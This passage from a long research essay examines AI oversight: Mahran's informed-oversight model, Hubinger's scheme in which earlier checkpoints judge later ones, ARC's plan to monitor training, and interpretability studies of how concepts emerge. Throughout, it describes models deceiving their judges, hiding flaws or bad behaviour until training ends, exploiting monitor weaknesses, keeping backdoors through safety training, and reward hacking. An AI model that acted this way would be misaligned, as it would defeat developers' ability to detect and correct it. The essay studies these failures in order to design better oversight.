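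The result depends on showing the boxes separately. If the overseer sees both boxes together, Mahran treats the pair as a third input, and the result does not cover the overseer's response to it. Two shades of white paint can look identical when seen on different days but show a visible edge when they are side by side on a wall. Similarly, comparing the boxes side by side might reveal a blind spot, though it would probably not help an overseer that had no idea what to look for inside a box.

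Mahran also assumes that the agent remembers nothing from one input to the next. Real overseers have memories and can keep records. The overseer at the press could notice that two identical-looking boxes left different stains after crushing, and conclude that it was missing something about boxes, without knowing what. Mahran writes that an agent can learn of a blind spot only from another agent that can tell the confused inputs apart, but his proof does not establish this for an agent with a memory. He also treats two inputs as either fully distinguishable or indistinguishable, whereas a neural network can confuse them to some degree.

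The overseer might instead test whether the learner can draw distinctions that the overseer cannot. Mahran studies this with what he calls an echo test. The evaluator sends the learner an input, and the learner passes if it sends back anything that looks the same to the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator can tell large boxes from small ones but cannot tell whether they are occupied. A learner that cannot tell large from small has to give the same reply to both, so it fails on one of them. A learner that can tell both a box's size and whether it is occupied can reply to a large occupied box with any large box and pass.

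| What the learner can distinguish | Result when the evaluator tests a large and a small box |
|---|---|
| Neither size nor whether a box is occupied | Fails at least once |
| Size only | Can pass every time |
| Size and whether a box is occupied | Can pass every time |

A pass therefore shows that the learner can distinguish at least as much as the evaluator, but not whether it can distinguish more. Mahran proves that no test the evaluator can grade would reveal more about what the learner can distinguish. An overseer therefore cannot use such tests to confirm that it knows everything the learner knows, which informed oversight requires. Asking harder questions does not help if the learner can work out how the evaluator sees things and answer accordingly. The theorem shows only that such answers exist, and a real learner might be unable to find them or might have no reason to hide what it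 knows.

The echo test can also mislead a developer who suspects that a model is hiding an ability and treats every failure as a sign of concealment. A thorough version of the test will flag every honest model that cannot make some distinction the evaluator can. But a model that can make more distinctions than the evaluator and imitates the evaluator's level perfectly will never fail. Mahran suggests including honest but weaker models in any trial of a method for detecting concealment, to see how often the method flags them.

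Looking inside the learner avoids some of this problem. Arbital discusses letting the overseer see the learner's thought processes as well as its action, so that it can use all the information the learner has. But the overseer then has to understand something about how the learner's mind is built, and Arbital describes a solution that works for many kinds of mind as preferable. An overseer that has the concept of a box but not of a man would also fail to recognise the learner's thoughts about a man.

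The overseer might still notice that the learner treats two boxes differently. If a tool that reads the learner's internal activity gives different readings for two boxes that look the same to the overseer, the learner must be distinguishing them, which would be a useful warning. But if the readings are the same, the tool may be failing to detect a difference. Mahran proves that such a tool must lose nothing in the representation it reads in order to establish that the learner does not distinguish two inputs.

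A group of overseers can also distinguish more than any one of its members can. Suppose one overseer can tell heavy boxes from light ones and another can tell warm boxes from cold ones. A heavy box may contain bricks, and a warm box may have been standing in the sun, but a box that is both heavy and warm is more likely to contain a man. In Mahran's model, a new overseer adds to what the group can distinguish only if it can tell apart two inputs that no other member can.

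This matters for amplification, which often uses many copies of one model. A thousand identical copies looking at the same box can distinguish no more than one copy can. Amplification could still help if it gives the copies a new instrument or has them compare boxes in ways a single copy would not. Mahran allows a model and its tools to count as one agent, which may have a finer partition than the model alone. An informed overseer must also recognise which distinctions matter.

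### Harm that the learner does not foresee

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* has a similar aim, which is for oversight to come as close as possible to that of a person who fully understood why the AI system produced its output. According to the paper, such oversight would not catch side effects the system did not foresee. Christiano's standard has the same limit because it compares the overseer's beliefs with the learner's, and both may be wrong.

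Before the learner at the press could tell which boxes were occupied, only opening the boxes would have revealed the harm. This is a reason to test actions in the world as well as to study the learner. If one box in 500 is occupied, though, opening 100 boxes at random gives about an 18 per cent chance of finding a man, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 1,500.

### Checking without understanding

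In some fields, an overseer can safely approve work it does not understand. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. A person can then accept the theorem without knowing how the mathematician found the proof or why it works, but does need to understand what the theorem states and check that its definitions mean what they appear to mean. Mathematicians still have to read and judge proofs that no computer has checked, because these may contain errors.

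A similar check would be useful for harmful actions, but somebody would first have to state formally what the action must not do. The overseer that knows only boxes could require a proof that the press never crushes a box heavier than 100 kilograms. The learner could supply a valid proof and then crush a 90-kilogram box with a man inside. To require that the press never crush a person, the overseer would need the concept it lacks. It would also need to connect the word "person" in the proof to what is in the box, perhaps through a sensor, and the proof would be only as reliable as that sensor.

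Formal checks can still prevent particular harms that people already know how to describe. The owner of the network could require a proof that a program never writes outside its own part of the computer's memory, which would block a well-known type of attack. But the program might still be able to switch off the alarms, and the owner would have to think of that possibility before adding a requirement to rule it out.

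## Letting an earlier checkpoint judge a later one

A formal check can only rule out harms that someone has already described. In a 2019 online exchange with Wei Dai, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger suggested using an earlier checkpoint of the learner as the judge, with amplification to help it keep up. Such a judge might also recognise harms nobody had listed. Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, raised several objections.

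Training produces a series of checkpoints M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Amp(Mᵢ) is the amplified version of checkpoint i, such as a person who can consult many copies of Mᵢ. Hubinger had iterated amplification in mind, so training reduces

L = E[‖M(x) − Amp(M)(x)‖],

the average distance between the model's answers and those of its amplified version over many questions x. A model could give the right answers throughout training and still do something terrible later. Hubinger therefore added a separate inspection, in which an amplified checkpoint looks inside later models for deception or other dangerous behaviour.

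Watching the model behave well is a poor substitute for looking inside it. Hubinger's post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a model that misbehaves at random with some unknown probability. If every probability is equally likely at the outset, and the model then acts acceptably n times in a row, the chance of at least one unacceptable action in the next m is

m / (n + m + 1).

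After 1,000 good actions, the chance of at least one bad action is about 1 per cent over the next ten actions and 50 per cent over the next thousand. A model that can tell whether it is still in training could do worse, because it could hold back its bad behaviour until training ends.

### How the inspections work

Suppose a flaw takes at least r steps of training to develop. At step i + r − 1, Amp(Mᵢ) inspects every model from Mᵢ₊₁ to Mᵢ₊ᵣ₋₁. If it finds a flaw developing, the developers go back to the checkpoint just before the flaw began and retrain in a way that avoids it.

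Suppose i is 5 and r is 4. The developers trust M₅, and a flaw that starts after M₅ cannot fully develop before M₉. They train M₆, M₇ and M₈, then have Amp(M₅) inspect all three before training M₉. If M₆ looks fine but M₇ shows the beginnings of a flaw, they discard M₇ and M₈ and restart from M₆. If all three pass, M₈ could become the trusted checkpoint, and Amp(M₈) would inspect M₉, M₁₀ and M₁₁.

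*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* defines r as the number of steps before a model can deceive the judge into thinking it is acceptable, so a flaw counts as complete only at that point. M₆ might already be dangerous, but this is tolerable as long as Amp(M₅) can still detect the danger and nobody has put M₆ to use.

Neither the post nor the exchange gives a way to measure r. If the developers believe r is 4 but it is really 2, M₇ may already be able to fool Amp(M₅) by the inspection at step 8. In his later overview of safety proposals, Hubinger warns that inspections must be frequent enough to catch deception as it first appears, because a deceptive model may start to hide the evidence. Frequent inspections are the cautious choice, but each one takes time and computing power.

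Dai was puzzled that a larger r, which ought to make the problem easier, gives the judge a longer series of models to inspect. Hubinger answered that the judge could use binary search to find the last model it can still oversee. With 1,000 checkpoints, it would start with number 500. If it can oversee that one, it tries number 750, and otherwise number 250. Each inspection halves the remaining range, so ten are enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. When r is 4, the search takes two inspections instead of three.

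Binary search works only if oversight, once lost, stays lost. Suppose a flaw becomes visible at checkpoint 300, but by checkpoint 450 the model has learned to hide it. The judge starts at checkpoint 500, wrongly concludes that nothing is wrong, and moves on to later checkpoints. It never inspects the checkpoints where the flaw was visible, which a judge inspecting the whole series would have reached. The search also requires every inspection to be correct. If each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, a search with ten inspections gets them all right only about 60 per cent of the time.

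### Why use an earlier model?

If M₈ judged itself, any flaw in M₈ could also corrupt its verdict. M₅ stopped learning before step 6, so it cannot have picked up a harmful goal that training instilled at step 7. M₅ may have its own flaws, but M₆ would probably inherit them, and replacing the judge with a later model would not remove them.

Developers also know more about M₅, because they have already inspected it and have had longer to see how it behaves. Hubinger thinks a judge also needs to know how and why each part of a model came about during training. Saved checkpoints provide some of that history. If M₇ has a structure that M₆ lacks, the developers know which step produced it and can examine that step's data.

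M₅ has the same design as the models it inspects and shares most of their concepts, so it is probably better at interpreting them than an unrelated model or an unaided person would be. The developers also already have a copy of M₅, and they can run as many instances of it as they can afford.

Hubinger's judge only has to assess models that training could reach from the last trusted checkpoint. In a related discussion, he said that anyone who must decide whether an arbitrary finished model is deceptive has already lost, and that the aim should be to prevent training from leading to deception. Another participant disagreed, arguing that an overseer trained specifically to detect deception might become very good at it unless the model was much smarter. But that training would need reliable examples of deceptive and honest models, and nobody can label those examples when a harm depends on a concept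 that nobody has.

### Four premises

The proposal works if the following are all true:

1. Neighbouring checkpoints differ only slightly, so the judge is never far behind the models it inspects.
2. Amplification closes the remaining gap, so Amp(Mᵢ) understands everything relevant that those models know.
3. None of those models can lead the judge into a confident but mistaken approval.
4. When the judge finds a flaw, the developers can train it away.

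Trust is then extended along the series as in a proof by induction. People check the first model, then use its amplified version to check the next few, and so on. But small errors accumulate over a long series. If each handover independently has a 99 per cent chance of going well, the chance that 100 handovers all go well is about 37 per cent.

Hubinger expects future training methods to stay slow and continuous enough to keep neighbouring checkpoints close together. Dai is less sure, because people sometimes see where a line of improvement is heading and skip the steps in between, and a training method might learn to do the same.

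### The man in the box

Suppose M₅ has only the concept of a box, while M₈ can tell which boxes hold a man. Without amplification, M₅ approves when M₈ flattens a box with a man inside, just as the original overseer did. M₅ may lack any harmful goal that M₈ has acquired, but it also lacks the concept it needs to reject the action. Whether it does reject the action therefore depends on what amplification and inspection add.

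Inspecting the checkpoints' internal activity could give the judge a clue. It might show every checkpoint the same two boxes, equal in size and weight, and compare the responses. Suppose M₅ and M₆ respond to both boxes identically, M₇ responds a little differently to each, and M₈ clearly distinguishes them. This would reveal that training introduced a new distinction at step 7, but not whether the distinction is between occupied and empty boxes or between damp and dry cardboard. A learner picks up many harmless distinctions, so a judge that rejected every model with a new one would soon halt training. To do better, the judge would need amplification to give M₅ the concept of a man.

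Restarting from M₆ would not save the man either. M₆ also crushes occupied boxes, but without knowing that anyone is inside. If M₆ and M₈ both crush every box, both average −1 per box, and retraining M₆ on the same ratings gives it no incentive to stop. After the restart, inspecting the learner could no longer reveal the harm, because the learner would not know about it. The restart would help if M₈ had begun to seek out occupied boxes for their slightly higher rating, since it would remove that preference, which lowered the average to about −18.8. Preventing the remaining deaths requires somebody to understand what was wrong with the ratings and change them.

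### Can training find the judge's mistakes?

If a model is planning to deceive its judge, inspecting its thoughts might reveal the plan. Dai pointed out that a model can also exploit a judge without planning to. It may be thinking about something unrelated that happens to cause the judge to make a mistake. Training rewards whatever earns approval, so it strengthens that way of thinking.

For example, a learner might list the serial numbers of the boxes before each action, and the judge might have a quirk that makes it rate such actions more highly. Training would then make the habit more common. A judge that searched the learner for hostile plans would find only a harmless interest in serial numbers, because the search that found the judge's weakness happened in the training process rather than in the learner's planning.

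Hubinger called this a real concern but expected most of the worrying attacks to come from the model, since he thought the training process would be much less intelligent. Dai replied that an unintelligent process with enough computing power could optimise harder than the model and eventually find every weakness. He also expected researchers to make training methods smarter. Early in iterated amplification, the model and its judge are also both so limited that even a moderately smart training process could outdo them.

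Hubinger answered that training changes a learner slowly, so an attack should develop in visible stages and an inspector could catch it before it is complete. This works if the attack looks suspicious when partly developed. The habit of listing serial numbers looks innocent at every stage, and the judge's own quirk makes it look good throughout.

His better defence is that the judge can refuse approval whenever it is unsure, so it doesn't have to prove that a bad model is bad. Suppose the judge starts with a 20 per cent estimate that any new model is dangerous, and approves only when the estimate falls below 1 per cent. A model it cannot understand stays at 20 per cent and fails. To pass, a dangerous model would have to appear transparent while hiding what matters, which is harder than confusing the judge.

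The drawback of this caution is that good models must also be transparent enough to pass. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger writes that probably the most critical condition for his approach is that a model exists that is both competitive and verifiably acceptable. If ordinary training produces capable models that no judge can interpret, every model will fail inspection, and the developers will either give up or lower the standard.

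The judge's uncertainty also has to cover the right possibilities. In the post's scheme, the judge looks for a description of a situation in which the model might misbehave, then multiplies the probability of that situation by the probability that the model behaves unacceptably in it. M₈ crushes every occupied box, and 0.2 per cent of boxes are occupied, so the correct answer is 0.2 per cent per box. A judge with only the concept of a box cannot describe this situation, and it would not count the crushing as unacceptable even if somebody described it. It may confidently report zero even if nobody has deceived it.

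Hubinger also argued that many natural attacks exploit something the model knows and its overseer does not, and that informed oversight rules these out because Amp(M) should know everything M knows. Dai objected that other kinds of attack would remain. Hubinger's defence also faces a difficulty when the judge is an earlier checkpoint. Amp(M₈) might reasonably be expected to know what M₈ knows, since it can consult M₈, but Amp(M₅) knows it only if amplification has already made up the difference between M₅ and M₈. The defence therefore cannot support the third premise unless the second is true.

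A judge can also fail to detect deception by a model that knows less than it does. Hubinger's overview notes that hiding deception may be easier than finding it, depending on the tools available for reading the model. It adds that a judge is always at least as strong as the amplified models the learner has imitated, but the learner may become stronger than those models if it finds a more compact way to do what they do.

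How much a model gains from fooling the judge depends on where its training signal comes from. In Hubinger's version, the model learns its answers by imitation, and the judge only checks whether the model is safe. Dai was much more optimistic about this than about also using reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers the judge likes. He believed that Christiano and Ought, an organisation that ran experiments on breaking up questions, intended to use reinforcement learning for both answers and safety.

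*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) compares such schemes using subjective ratings of how likely the main system is to exploit the helper models that train or check it.

| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Debate and similar methods | Medium | High | High |
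| Tools that only audit the system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings support Dai's preference for imitation, but they still put the risk at medium. Hubinger cautioned that a model may benefit from gaming its inspection even if training never rewards this, because it may have acquired a goal of its own that the inspection threatens.

Developers could also show each copy of the checkpoint only a short piece of text, which leaves less room for an input that triggers a mistake. Hubinger thought a judge restricted this way was unlikely to be competitive. The rules for dividing the work among the copies could also contain mistakes that training could find.

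Dai asked how the judge would search for attacks, and how anyone could be sure it would catch all of them without constant false alarms. Hubinger replied that this was the hard part and still a very open question.

### Who judges the first models?

No trusted checkpoint exists at the start, so people have to inspect the earliest models themselves. Hubinger relies on those models being simple enough for people to understand with good tools. He expects people to drop out of this process fairly quickly. Copies of the model would then consult other copies without a person in charge.

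This makes later verdicts depend heavily on the first few. If people overlook a flaw in M₁, M₁ may overlook the same flaw in M₂, and the advantage of using a judge that predates the flaw is lost. Early models are also the least able to help with the inspection, but they are probably the least able to deceive anyone, so developers may have time to correct an early mistake if people keep checking some of the later models independently.

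People may not be able to keep checking for long. In his 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that methods for preventing malicious behaviour will probably fail once people cannot recognise it even when an AI adviser points it out. They would then be unable to tell whether the adviser had found a real threat or raised a false alarm.

### Can developers train a flaw away?

Developers who find a flaw in a model can keep training it until the flaw seems to disappear, or return to a checkpoint that never had it. Hubinger's later work gives a reason to return to the earlier checkpoint. In an interview with The Inside View, he discusses experiments in which researchers gave language models a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The behaviour persisted through safety training. Adversarial training, which penalises the model for bad behaviour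 on inputs found to provoke it, sometimes made the backdoor more robust.

The researchers inserted those backdoors on purpose, so the experiments don't measure how often ordinary training would produce one. But they show that good behaviour after further training is weak evidence that a flaw is gone. A checkpoint from before the flaw avoids this problem, provided the developers have correctly identified when the flaw began.

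Training again from an earlier checkpoint may produce the same flaw, because going back does not change the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) considers models that exploit mistakes in their reward and argues that the behaviour developers want is often only "metastable", meaning that it can last for a while but further training may displace it. A model that exploits the mistake earns more reward, so training tends to find that behaviour given enough time.

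Repeated restarts also favour flaws that the judge cannot see. Let a be the probability that a new run develops the flaw, and let b be the probability that the judge misses it. If the judge never rejects a good model and the developers restart until a run passes, the probability that the passing model has the flaw is

ab / (ab + 1 − a).

Suppose the judge passes every sound model and misses one flawed model in ten. If half of all runs develop the flaw, about 9 per cent of the models that pass will have it. If nine runs in ten develop it, about 47 per cent will, even though the judge is equally accurate, and the developers will need about five attempts for each model that passes. Hubinger mentioned retraining until an acceptable model turns up, but doubted it would be very competitive.

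The developers can lower *a* by changing the ratings or the training data before they restart. To do this well, they need to know why the flaw arose, so a judge that explains what it found is more useful than one that only rejects. An overseer that knows only boxes could not write better ratings if it were told only that "M₇ has developed a new distinction".

The judge's verdict could also become part of the training signal, so that gradient descent pushes the model towards passing the inspection. Hubinger favoured something like this because he thought transparency would be hard to achieve without a strong push. Inspections take substantial resources, so he suggested training a less demanding approximation to use between them. But a model trained this way can score well either by becoming safer or by becoming harder to catch. Christiano shares this worry about penalties in general, writing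 in *Returning to ARC* that penalising bad behaviour could produce models that still pursue reward but try harder to avoid the penalty, and that recent evidence has made this look more likely.

Using the judge only to decide when to go back to an earlier checkpoint puts less pressure on the model to hide its flaws than training directly against the judge's verdict. The formula above shows that some pressure remains.

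### ARC's plan to watch training

A newer research programme also relies on a model's training history, but it would replace the judge's opinion with a calculation. Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies how to use a neural network's parameters to predict its behaviour. A 2026 post by an ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, describes a plan to monitor training and record each new structure as it appears in the parameters. Those records would help a program estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the model until the estimate was acceptably small.

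ARC wants to watch training because a finished network may be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. If a network's parameters were scrambled this way, a judge that saw only the final model could not succeed, however intelligent it was. A record of how the structure formed might avoid this problem. Hubinger wanted his judge to see the training history for a similar reason. His checkpoint proposal inspects a batch of saved models every few steps, whereas ARC would look for structure as training adds it.

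The estimates must be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The post illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If you check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40, sampling gives an average of 40/1,000 = 0.04, assuming the rest are similar. The mechanistic method relies instead on an argument that the scores should balance out and that one number's score gives no information about another's. It therefore counts the unchecked scores as adding up to zero, and estimates an average of 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

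A model that behaves well only when it is observed would defeat the sampling method. It might not defeat an estimate derived from the model's structure, and an estimator has no preferences for a model to appeal to. But the estimator can still be wrong, and training against its output would select for behavior that exploits its errors, just as training against a judge does. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it, and ARC does not yet have one.

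According to the post, ARC's researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate, and continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. He thinks the work is worthwhile because he also sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before then.

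Even a perfect estimator would need a definition of catastrophe, so it has the same limit as a formal check. ARC's plan requires a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs or the resulting states of the world, and the post's author considers this the most neglected part of the work.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, an optional part of the plan, might help without such a definition. It would flag an output that looks good for an unusual reason. If the learner began to choose boxes because they were occupied, this method might detect that a new mechanism was producing the approved action, even if nobody at the plant knew what the mechanism was responding to. It would be less useful against a learner that knew about the man but kept crushing every box for the old reason. The post's author writes that he cannot explain how such a detector would work and doubts that any of his colleagues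 can.

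## Whether new concepts appear gradually enough

Hubinger expected training to stay smooth enough for an amplified earlier checkpoint to keep up with later models, and Dai was less sure. Hubinger only needed every model to have some predecessor that, once amplified, could oversee it. Understanding could therefore grow unevenly, or even suddenly, if amplification could cover the advance.

Dai thought that researchers might invent a training method that skips steps, or that a simpler training process might produce one. He imagined gradient descent with an added component that recognises where a series of updates is heading and jumps straight there. Such a method would leave no checkpoints to inspect between the start and end of the jump.

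The training method does not exist yet, so nobody can test it. But researchers have tracked how models learn concepts during ordinary gradient descent, and even there a model can change quickly even though each step is small.

### Small steps in the parameters

When a learner acquires a concept, its parameters change, its internal activity comes to represent that concept, and its behaviour may change too. Any of these changes can be gradual while another is abrupt.

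Suppose a learner with parameters θ produces the output f(θ), and one training step changes the parameters by δ. If f is smooth, there is some number K for which

|f(θ + δ) − f(θ)| ≤ K|δ|.

This limits how much the output can change, but K can be very large. If K is 10,000, a step of size 0.001 can change the output by as much as 10. Decisions can change even more abruptly. A learner that crushes a box whenever it expects a positive rating will stop if its estimate moves from +0.01 to −0.01.

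A concept can also appear quickly because several parts of the network have to work together. Say that one part, of strength a, detects a man in a box, and another, of strength b, passes this on to the learner's decision. The effect on the decision is s = ab. If training reduces the error ½(1 − s)² and the two strengths start out equal, then

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s).

Starting from an effect of one millionth, s takes about 5.8 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 2.2 more to reach 0.9, even though the training rule never changes. Progress is slow at first because strengthening either part achieves little while the other is weak.

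A model's parameters do not always change evenly during training. *Basic facts about language models during training* reports on Pythia, a set of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. In every model size studied, the distribution of some parameters' values changed shape relatively suddenly at about step 20,000 of 140,000. This is a reason not to assume that equal numbers of steps bring equal amounts of change, though it doesn't show that the models learned a new concept at that point.

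### How quickly concepts appear

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained it for a million steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. They scored positions from human games for concepts such as king safety and material (the value of each side's pieces). Some scores came from the chess engine Stockfish 8, and others from 116 definitions the researchers wrote themselves. They fitted probes, simple formulas that estimate a concept's value from the internal activity of AlphaZero's neural network. They graded most probes by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average.

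Probes began to read many concepts more accurately at around 32,000 training steps. Their score for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was very low early in training, improved substantially after 16,000 steps, passed 0.75 by 64,000 and levelled off at 128,000. AlphaZero's play changed at about the same time. For the first 25,000 steps, it had almost no preference between opening moves. Then, within 10,000 steps (1 per cent of its training), it fully adopted one of the most popular human openings, moving the king's pawn two squares.

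The researchers saved ten checkpoints during that change. If they had saved only 20 in total, evenly spaced, one might have had no opening preferences and the next a settled repertoire.

AlphaZero's results against its own earlier versions show how far a judge could fall behind if it were an earlier version of the learner. In games from tactical openings, the version at 64,000 training steps won 82.3 per cent of its games against the version at 32,000 steps and lost 4.1 per cent. The version at 128,000 steps won only 53.7 per cent against the version at 64,000, although twice as many steps separated them. Developers who want each judge to be about equally far behind therefore need to save checkpoints more often when the learner is improving quickly.

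In language models, the best-known sudden change is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a part of the network that brings information from earlier in a text to the current word. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text, a model with induction heads predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". This usually helps, but it makes the model worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter".

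Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 language models through training. Induction heads formed abruptly after the models had read between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the same period the models became much better at in-context learning, which is using earlier text to predict later text. Their prediction error, measured in nats, had been less than 0.15 lower on the 500th token than on the 50th, and the gap grew to about 0.4. For the large models, these changes came roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training.

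Models with a single layer never formed induction heads, which normally need two attention heads in different layers to work together, like the two parts in the calculation above. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough, single-layer models improved too. Removing induction heads from small models reduced in-context learning. For large models, the researchers had only correlations from 15 snapshots, and they acknowledge that two changes are more likely to coincide by chance when the snapshots are so far apart.

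Fifteen evenly spaced snapshots of a 250-billion-token run would be about 18 billion tokens apart, so the whole change could fall between two of them. To place ten snapshots within it, developers would need one every 250 million tokens, or 1,000 for the full run. They could save fewer by concentrating them around the change, but only if they knew when it would happen.

When induction heads formed, the models' overall error showed a bump, which developers could have used to decide when to look more closely. Most changes are much harder to see. Olsson and colleagues note that even learning arithmetic would barely change an average over so much text. At the press, a concept that matters for one box in 500 would probably leave no visible bump either.

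*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) confirmed in small models that the sudden improvement coincided with the formation of induction circuits. Heads in the first layer had contributed to the models' predictions earlier in training, but by the end, removing their direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. A model can therefore keep doing a task while the mechanism it uses changes.

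Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, explained the timing in a deliberately simple setting. They proved that training stayed within 19 dimensions of the space of possible parameters, and found that just three of these accounted for the induction head. The time the head took to form grew with the square of the length of the text. If developers could make such predictions for real models, they would know when to save more checkpoints. But the result also suggests that the total distance the parameters have moved is a poor way to detect a new mechanism, because the mechanism may involve only a few directions of change.

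### Progress that behaviour does not show

Sometimes a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly becomes good at examples it has never seen, which researchers call grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the test until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent.

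By analysing the finished network, the researchers found that it turned each number into a rotation around a circle and combined the rotations. It did this with waves of five particular frequencies. They went back to the earlier checkpoints and measured how well each one performed with only those frequencies, and how well it performed without them. This revealed three phases:

| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Test performance |
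|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | Poor |
| 1,400–9,400 | The general method forms gradually | Still poor |
| 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Improves suddenly |

Tests alone would have shown no change during the 8,000 passes when the network was forming the method. An inspector who knew which frequencies to look for could have saved a checkpoint only every 2,000 passes and still had about four to examine from that period.

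This supports Hubinger's expectation that an inspector could catch a flaw while it is developing. It is less encouraging about the judge, because a checkpoint from pass 9,000 contains most of the general method but still fails the test, so it would judge additions badly. Two checkpoints can have similar internals and very different abilities. Developers might be able to strengthen the earlier one by removing its memorised answers, but they would have to know which parts to keep.

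Nanda and colleagues knew this only because they had studied the finished network. They also had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, researchers still typically derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Using an early checkpoint to judge a later one is harder, because the early checkpoint has to recognise the beginnings of a concept without having the completed version to work from.

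*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) offers measures of hidden progress that don't require analyzing the particular task. They worked across the paper's settings, but are harder to interpret than measures built around a known method. At the press, an overseer might learn from them that the learner was developing something new, but not that it had to do with men in boxes. That would still help the overseer decide when to save more checkpoints.

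The timing also depends on the training set-up. The review describes later experiments in which researchers produced or eliminated grokking by changing the initial size of the parameters. Other researchers explained grokking as a competition between memorising and a more efficient general method, and correctly predicted that a network could also lose the general method. Developers therefore cannot rely on one training run to schedule inspections for the next, or assume that a concept will stay once it has appeared.

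### Following features through language-model training

Modular addition has a single correct method, which people can work out in full. For language models, researchers study features, which are recurring patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Searching each checkpoint separately produces different lists of features that researchers cannot easily match up. A crosscoder solves this by fitting one shared list to several checkpoints and estimating how strongly each feature is present in each checkpoint.

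Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how three language models learned grammar, such as whether a verb should be singular or plural. The accuracy of one model, Pythia-1B, rose from chance to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of its training. OLMo-1B's accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its internal activity kept changing up to 3 trillion. Developers who inspected OLMo-1B only when its grammar scores jumped would not have examined nearly 99 per cent of its training.

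The researchers also estimated when each feature mattered. For each checkpoint c, they calculated IE(c), the effect that removing the feature would have on the model's preference for the correct word. The share belonging to checkpoint c is

|IE(c)| / (|IE(c₁)| + |IE(c₂)| + |IE(c₃)|).

One feature in Pythia-1B responded to the letters "man", usually as a noun but sometimes in phrases such as "manned aircraft". About 52 per cent of its measured effect on the grammar task came at 1 billion tokens, 1 per cent at 4 billion, and 46 per cent at 286 billion. The feature may still have been active at 4 billion tokens and useful for something else. But an inspector who tested only whether it affected this task would detect it at 1 billion tokens, miss it at 4 billion and detect it again at 286 billion. The binary search that Hubinger suggested could easily go wrong with a concept like this.

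Ge, Shu and colleagues found in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) that most features began to form around a specific point in training, while more complex ones emerged later. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports a similar early burst of new features in two smaller Pythia models, where the rate of appearance fell about fortyfold in the first 1,000 steps and about tenfold more over the remaining 142,000.

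These results suggest saving many checkpoints early and fewer later, but even a low rate of new features adds up over a long period. At one four-hundredth of the initial rate, 142,000 steps produce as many new features as 355 steps at the start. If later features tend to be more complex, they are also more worrying, because people and early checkpoints are less likely to have the concepts they represent. A crosscoder fitted to a handful of snapshots can show that a feature appeared between two of them, but not whether it took 500 steps or 50,000.

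The choice of checkpoints can change which features seem to exist. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied the part of Pythia-1B that turns internal activity into predictions of the next token. When the crosscoder included checkpoints from near the start of training, 24.1 per cent of its features appeared early and then faded. When the researchers fitted it to 32 checkpoints from step 256 onwards, only 0.02 per cent did. Fading had not finished by step 256, because about 25 per cent of the first crosscoder's features still faded when the researchers looked only at what happened after that step. The model was the same throughout, so the difference came from how they had fitted the crosscoders.

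Compared with the earlier studies, this work follows thousands of features at once, in models trained on ordinary text. Nobody has to name the features beforehand, which an overseer couldn't do for a concept it lacks. But people still have to interpret the features the crosscoder finds, usually by looking at the examples that activate each one most strongly. An overseer that knows only boxes could look at a hundred occupied boxes and conclude that the feature detects heavy boxes.

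### Dating a concept

To choose a judge from before the learner acquired a concept, developers need to know when the learner acquired it. McGrath and colleagues point out that no value of a probe's r² between 0 and 1 marks when a network begins to represent a concept. A probe may also succeed by detecting something correlated with the concept. For example, if most heavy boxes hold men, a probe for men might be detecting weight instead.

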